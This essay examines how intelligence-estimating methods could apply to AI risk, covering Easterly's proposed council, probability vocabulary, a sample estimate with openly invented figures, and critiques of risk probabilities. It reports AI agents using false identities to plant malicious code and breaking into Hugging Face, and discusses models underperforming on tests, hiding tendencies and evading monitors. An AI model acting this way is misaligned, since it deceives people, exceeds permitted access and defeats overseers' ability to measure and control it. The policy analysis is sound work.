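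## Proposals to apply intelligence estimating to AI risk

Public calls for a national intelligence estimate on advanced AI, or for a Team B on AI risk, are rare. Congress could ask for an estimate. The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, reminded the congressional intelligence committees in the *Steady State Letter to SSCI and HPSCI* that they can request one on any major subject and that the law requires estimates to include alternative views.

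Intelligence agencies have published little about the dangers of AI. In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, Klippenstein (2026) counted only three statements about these dangers in the 2026 threat assessment, one of which calls it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines". He takes this as a sign that warnings of an AI apocalypse are exaggerated. But three statements in a survey of every national threat do not show that the agencies studied the question and found little danger.

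Most existing proposals borrow one part of the intelligence process, such as its regular meetings, its vocabulary or its way of judging threats.

### A weekly council and a permanent center

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, made the most detailed proposal. In an August 2026 essay, which ran in the Oman Observer as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, she asks the government to convene a weekly AI risks council. Technical leaders from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would meet senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of Chinese models.

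The council would look for the most dangerous plausible explanation of these signals and consider what the government should do if it were true. After each meeting it would write a classified assessment of the most plausible scenarios, with the evidence for and against them, the main gaps in knowledge, and steps to reduce the risk. One senior White House official would receive the assessment and could order more tests, call an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks this would need no new agency or law. CISA had already brought competing companies together to share information about cyber threats, though she admits the effort was imperfect.

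Two recent incidents prompted the essay. An Anthropic agent attempting to plant malicious code in open-source software used false identities to try to trick someone into running the code. OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions there. OpenAI took several days to realize that its agents were responsible. Easterly compared these incidents to the warnings before the September 11, 2001, attacks. The House intelligence committee drew the same parallel in a report at about the same time, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026).

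Such warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, because people forget the false ones, such as the early reports of missiles in Cuba. Easterly's question also favors one kind of answer, as Team B's instructions did. If each weekly meeting had a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm, the White House official would get about five false alarms a year and might start to ignore all alarms.

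Requiring evidence against each scenario offers some protection. The question is also more useful for choosing precautions than for judging what is likely. An extra test of an AI model is usually cheaper and less dangerous than the spy flights John McCone urged over Cuba.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) offers, as one option for discussion, a permanent center modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. It would combine intelligence, operational planning and policy analysis but would not direct AI development. Another option is for agencies to agree on signposts of danger, such as AI systems that can automate much of research and development or work alone for long periods. The report came out of a meeting of about 80 people at the Capitol in September 2025, held with the Future of Life Institute, which also paid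 for the report.

Both the council and the hub would break Sherman Kent's rule that estimators stay out of policy. This would probably make their advice more useful, but people who had recommended a burdensome precaution would have a reason to keep believing in the danger.

### Borrowing the vocabulary and the methods

A 2024 proposal recommends that AI safety researchers use the probability terms of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which "likely" means at least 66 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1 percent. The terms have remained in use for decades in a controversial field. They work less well for very small risks, because a 0.4 percent chance of human extinction and a one-in-a-million chance would both be "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is 4,000 times larger. The proposal also suggests putting the number in the sentence, which helped readers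 most in Mandel and Irwin's experiment.

Under a 2026 proposal, analysts would treat AI test scores as warning signs. They would judge the threat from an AI system by its capabilities, because its intentions are so unclear. They would extend trends to estimate the earliest plausible date a dangerous ability could appear, and question the assumption that progress will leave enough time for oversight to adapt. Governments would decide beforehand how to respond when a model crossed a given threshold.

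Writing down that assumption is useful even though structured techniques have a poor record of improving accuracy. Extending the trend is riskier, because a high test score does not show that anyone can or will use the ability to cause harm, just as a Soviet factory's capacity did not show how many missiles the Soviets would deploy.

Admirers of net assessment suggest comparing AI developers over many years, including how their internal incentives affect what they build, and looking for ways to limit the competition as well as win it. The method could also compare AI capabilities with the safeguards against them. In a hypothetical example, AI agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions a year and monitors catch 90 percent, missing 100. If the monitors improve to 95 percent while attempts rise to 10,000, they miss 500. A report covering only the monitors' catch rate would show the improvement but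 not the fivefold rise in missed actions.

### What an estimate might look like

A national estimate could assess whether AI will take over AI research and what would follow. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on ways to "pace" such automation. The Washington think tank IFP reviewed their case in August and found strong evidence that AI was taking over more of the work. The length of software tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. In one open-ended research project, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement, against 23 percent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time.

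IFP found less agreement about whether this was speeding up AI progress in general. Anthropic's own tests showed capabilities growing faster, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI did not. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's progress supports the company's account.

**The estimate sketched here is an illustration, and its probabilities are invented.** Its terms of reference set out three questions:

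1. By the end of 2028, will AI systems at an American company choose, run and interpret nearly all research experiments for three months, with people only setting goals and approving results?
2. If so, will AI capabilities grow at least three times as fast over the following year as they did in 2025, on independent tests chosen in advance?
3. If both happen, will an AI system acting outside its operators' control cause at least $1 billion in damage during that year?

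The estimators assume that American policy stays the same, and they do not recommend changes to it.

| Key judgment | Likelihood | Confidence | Reason for the confidence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research is almost fully automated | Likely (70%) | Moderate | Engineering skill is well measured, but evidence on choosing experiments comes mostly from companies |
| If so, progress becomes three times as fast | Roughly even chance (50%) | Low | Company and independent tests conflict |
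| If both, an uncontrolled AI causes $1 billion in damage | Unlikely (30%) | Low | Known incidents have done little harm |
| All three happen | Very unlikely (about 10%) | Low | The result depends on two poorly supported judgments |

The last row shows why the numbers should stay in the text. An official who read only "very unlikely" might not realize that the estimators saw a one-in-ten chance.

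One agency dissents on the second judgment and puts it at 20 percent. It thinks AI may improve quickly at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but more slowly at other work. Another agency trusts the companies' internal data more and puts the judgment at 80 percent. If both accept the other two figures, the first agency's total is about 4 percent and the second's is about 17 percent. The estimate includes both dissents and the reasons for them, instead of merging them into a single range as the agencies did with enemy strength in Vietnam.

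The estimators also list what they don't know. They have little information about how much computing power companies give to experiments designed by AI, how unreleased models behave, or how far Chinese companies have automated their research.

Finally, the estimate lists signs to watch and how much each would change the judgment. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that independent tests will show faster progress by the end of 2027 if the threefold speedup is coming, and a 15 percent chance if it isn't. The second judgment should then rise from 50 to 80 percent if the tests show faster progress, and fall to 32 percent if they don't. Before the test results arrive, agencies can find out whether they disagree about these figures.

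### Who holds the evidence

The agencies settled most of the missile dispute in 1961 with their own satellites, but much of the best evidence about AI is inside American companies. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that government needed to understand the technology better, partly because government was not developing it. The agencies mainly collect information abroad. IFP wants them to learn more about foreign AI development and to protect American companies from threats, but the agencies would learn little from either about the risks those companies create.

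The government has begun to ask for access. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing new models before their release. *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I.* (Easterly, 2026) reports that he had dropped an earlier version, with a longer review, hours before he was due to sign it. A White House official said that agencies had finished a framework for the reviews by August 1, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. The government had not made the text public. A review before release would reveal little about a model that a company used only for its own research.

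In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside assessors deeper access. Analysts who see only a company's summary of its tests are in much the same position as those who had to judge Curveball from another intelligence service's notes. Assessors inside a company can look for evidence that its published reports leave out, which makes a good estimate more feasible. But the company can usually withdraw access, and assessors may hesitate to publish something that would lead it to do so. Estimators would therefore need to know what the assessors could not examine and what the company had removed from their reports.

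### Capability and intention

Intelligence analysts usually distinguish capabilities from intentions, but this is harder to do with an AI system. Researchers measure its capabilities by giving it tasks, so a model that deliberately did badly would seem less capable than it is. A model that recognized a test could also hide its tendencies.

AI researchers can copy a model and test it repeatedly in slightly different situations to see how consistently it behaves, an advantage Kent did not have when he estimated what Khrushchev would do. However, Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that even if experts find that models keep up a deception 85 percent of the time, they still do not know when a model would start to deceive or how society would respond.

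The risk of misuse also depends on human intentions. Intelligence agencies have long experience judging the intentions of foreign terrorists and governments, so they could contribute more to an estimate of misuse than to an estimate of a model's own goals.

### Whether feedback would come in time

In July 2025 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told The Washington Times (2025) that it was "still unclear" when AI might match people at all cognitive tasks. Sixteen months later, Croxton reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive in 2027. If they are right, an estimate that takes six to eight months, as the big estimates of Soviet forces often did, could be out of date by the time the agencies approve it.

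The agencies can work faster, though in the hurried Iraq estimate they repeated mistakes from earlier papers. A council that met weekly could keep up with events but would have less time to check each claim. It could reduce this problem by keeping one set of probabilities and updating them as evidence arrived, instead of starting again each week.

Quick feedback also requires judgments that events can contradict. In June 2026 the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could get past current cyber defenses within months, according to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*. The short deadline helps, but the warning as reported does not specify which defenses or how often attackers would have to succeed. Hackers got past some defenses long before they had AI, so another successful attack would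 not settle whether the agencies were right.

### The customer and the interests involved

Albert Wohlstetter's team advised the Air Force, which could move its own bombers. The White House official Easterly proposes could order government tests, but companies would still make most decisions about their models unless the law required otherwise. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a committee of both houses to deal with automated AI research. Such a committee could also receive the assessments, which would make it harder for one official to suppress an unwelcome one.

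Rehearsals could help estimators find out what these customers need. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six sessions in which participants responded to simulated intelligence reports about a crisis during the development of highly advanced AI and recommended what the president should do. Estimators could watch for missing facts that delay a decision and add questions about them to their terms of reference.

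On Easterly's council, company leaders would help judge the danger of their own products and their competitors'. The Air Force had a similar conflict of interest in estimating Soviet missiles, but its bias was easier to predict. An AI company might play down a danger to avoid restrictions, or exaggerate it to encourage licensing rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for such rules. Klippenstein recounts this and adds that LeCun and Andrew Ng, another critic, favored openly released models, which licensing would hurt. The council would need company experts to explain the evidence, but people without a stake in the result should write the assessment and record which companies disagreed.

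Politics could affect which risks the agencies studied. The chairman of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence said its 2027 intelligence bill has a strong focus on "the global AI race". Ben Buchanan, whose testimony to the committee compared AI with the threat before September 11, concluded that the United States should keep its lead and deny China the same capabilities. An estimate for readers with these priorities might examine Chinese models closely and say much less about American ones. Analysts also know that the National Intelligence Council's leaders lost their jobs after the council contradicted the White House on Venezuela.

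### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept forecasts of AI milestones, so they would have little objection in principle to the first row of the sample estimate. But they reject using the probability of human extinction to make policy. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster needs past cases, a reliable theory or a relevant track record to convince a skeptic, and that nobody has any of these for extinction by AI.

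Forecasters of AI risk rely on personal judgment because they lack close precedents and an adequate theory. Insurers can count accidents among similar drivers, but forecasters can learn little from the extinction of animal species about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. They also have no theory of technological progress and government comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand that physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. Forecasters' judgments about AI vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less.

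Narayanan and Kapoor also think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a probability alone does not provide one. Officials may interpret the number differently than its author intended. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 percent.

Their argument about track records builds on how hard it is to score forecasts of rare disasters. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to show reliably that the first is better.

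The number is so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would affect both forecasters equally. A rough calculation then gives about 80,000 questions, or about 800 if every question concerned an event with less than a 1 percent chance. But nobody could come up with 800 rare AI disasters to ask about, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

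Officials who refuse to put a number on the risk still have to judge how large it is. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. This is also a claim about probability, and it has no more past cases to support it than a numerical estimate does, though they promised to defend it in a later essay.

They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates, much as robust decision making does, and that help even if the risk is negligible. The second condition is too strict. It would rule out fire insurance, which is a waste of money for someone whose house has a negligible chance of burning but can be worthwhile for others. Officials need at least a rough idea of how large a risk is to decide whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile.

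The objection is still a good reason to leave a probability of extinction out of the key judgments. The estimators could instead give probabilities for steps observable within a few years, and explain in words why the agencies disagree about what might follow.

### Separating ignorance from chance

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability does not show how much an expert does not know. He imagines a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. One side in six is known to have a star, and he calls this share Belief. Two sides are known to be blank, so at most four in six could have stars, and he calls this share Plausibility. If stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is one in three.

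Lohn applies this to a study in which a skeptical group and a worried group of forecasters gave probabilities of extinction that differed by a factor of 250. He constructed the figures in the table to show how the groups could still agree about the evidence in favor.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
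| Extinction, skeptical group | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Extinction, worried group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for an outcome by the total evidence for and against it, ignoring the unknown part. In this example, the groups disagree about how strong the evidence against extinction is, so more arguments about how AI might kill everyone would not resolve their dispute. Nobody asked the real forecasters for these figures, so their reasons may have been different.

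The method has problems of its own. Someone who thought each hidden side of the die had an even chance of carrying a star would put the probability at 42 percent instead of 33. The results also depend on how analysts combine experts' estimates. Suppose one expert assigns 15 percent to a catastrophe and another assigns 20 percent. If both leave the remaining probability unassigned and their evidence is independent, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32 percent. If both instead assign the remainder to no catastrophe, it is 3 or 4 percent, depending on the combination rule. Experts who have read the same papers don't have independent evidence, so combining their estimates requires another rule.

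Lohn admits that the combination rules can give strange results and that his measures may be no more accurate than probabilities. He would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event.

Those two questions would improve the sample estimate, whose second and third judgments both have low confidence, but for different reasons. The evidence about the speed of progress conflicts, so the agencies could try to find out why the tests disagree. There is hardly any evidence about how much damage an uncontrolled AI would do, so they would have to look for new sources. An official deciding whether to pay for a precaution now would still need the probabilities.
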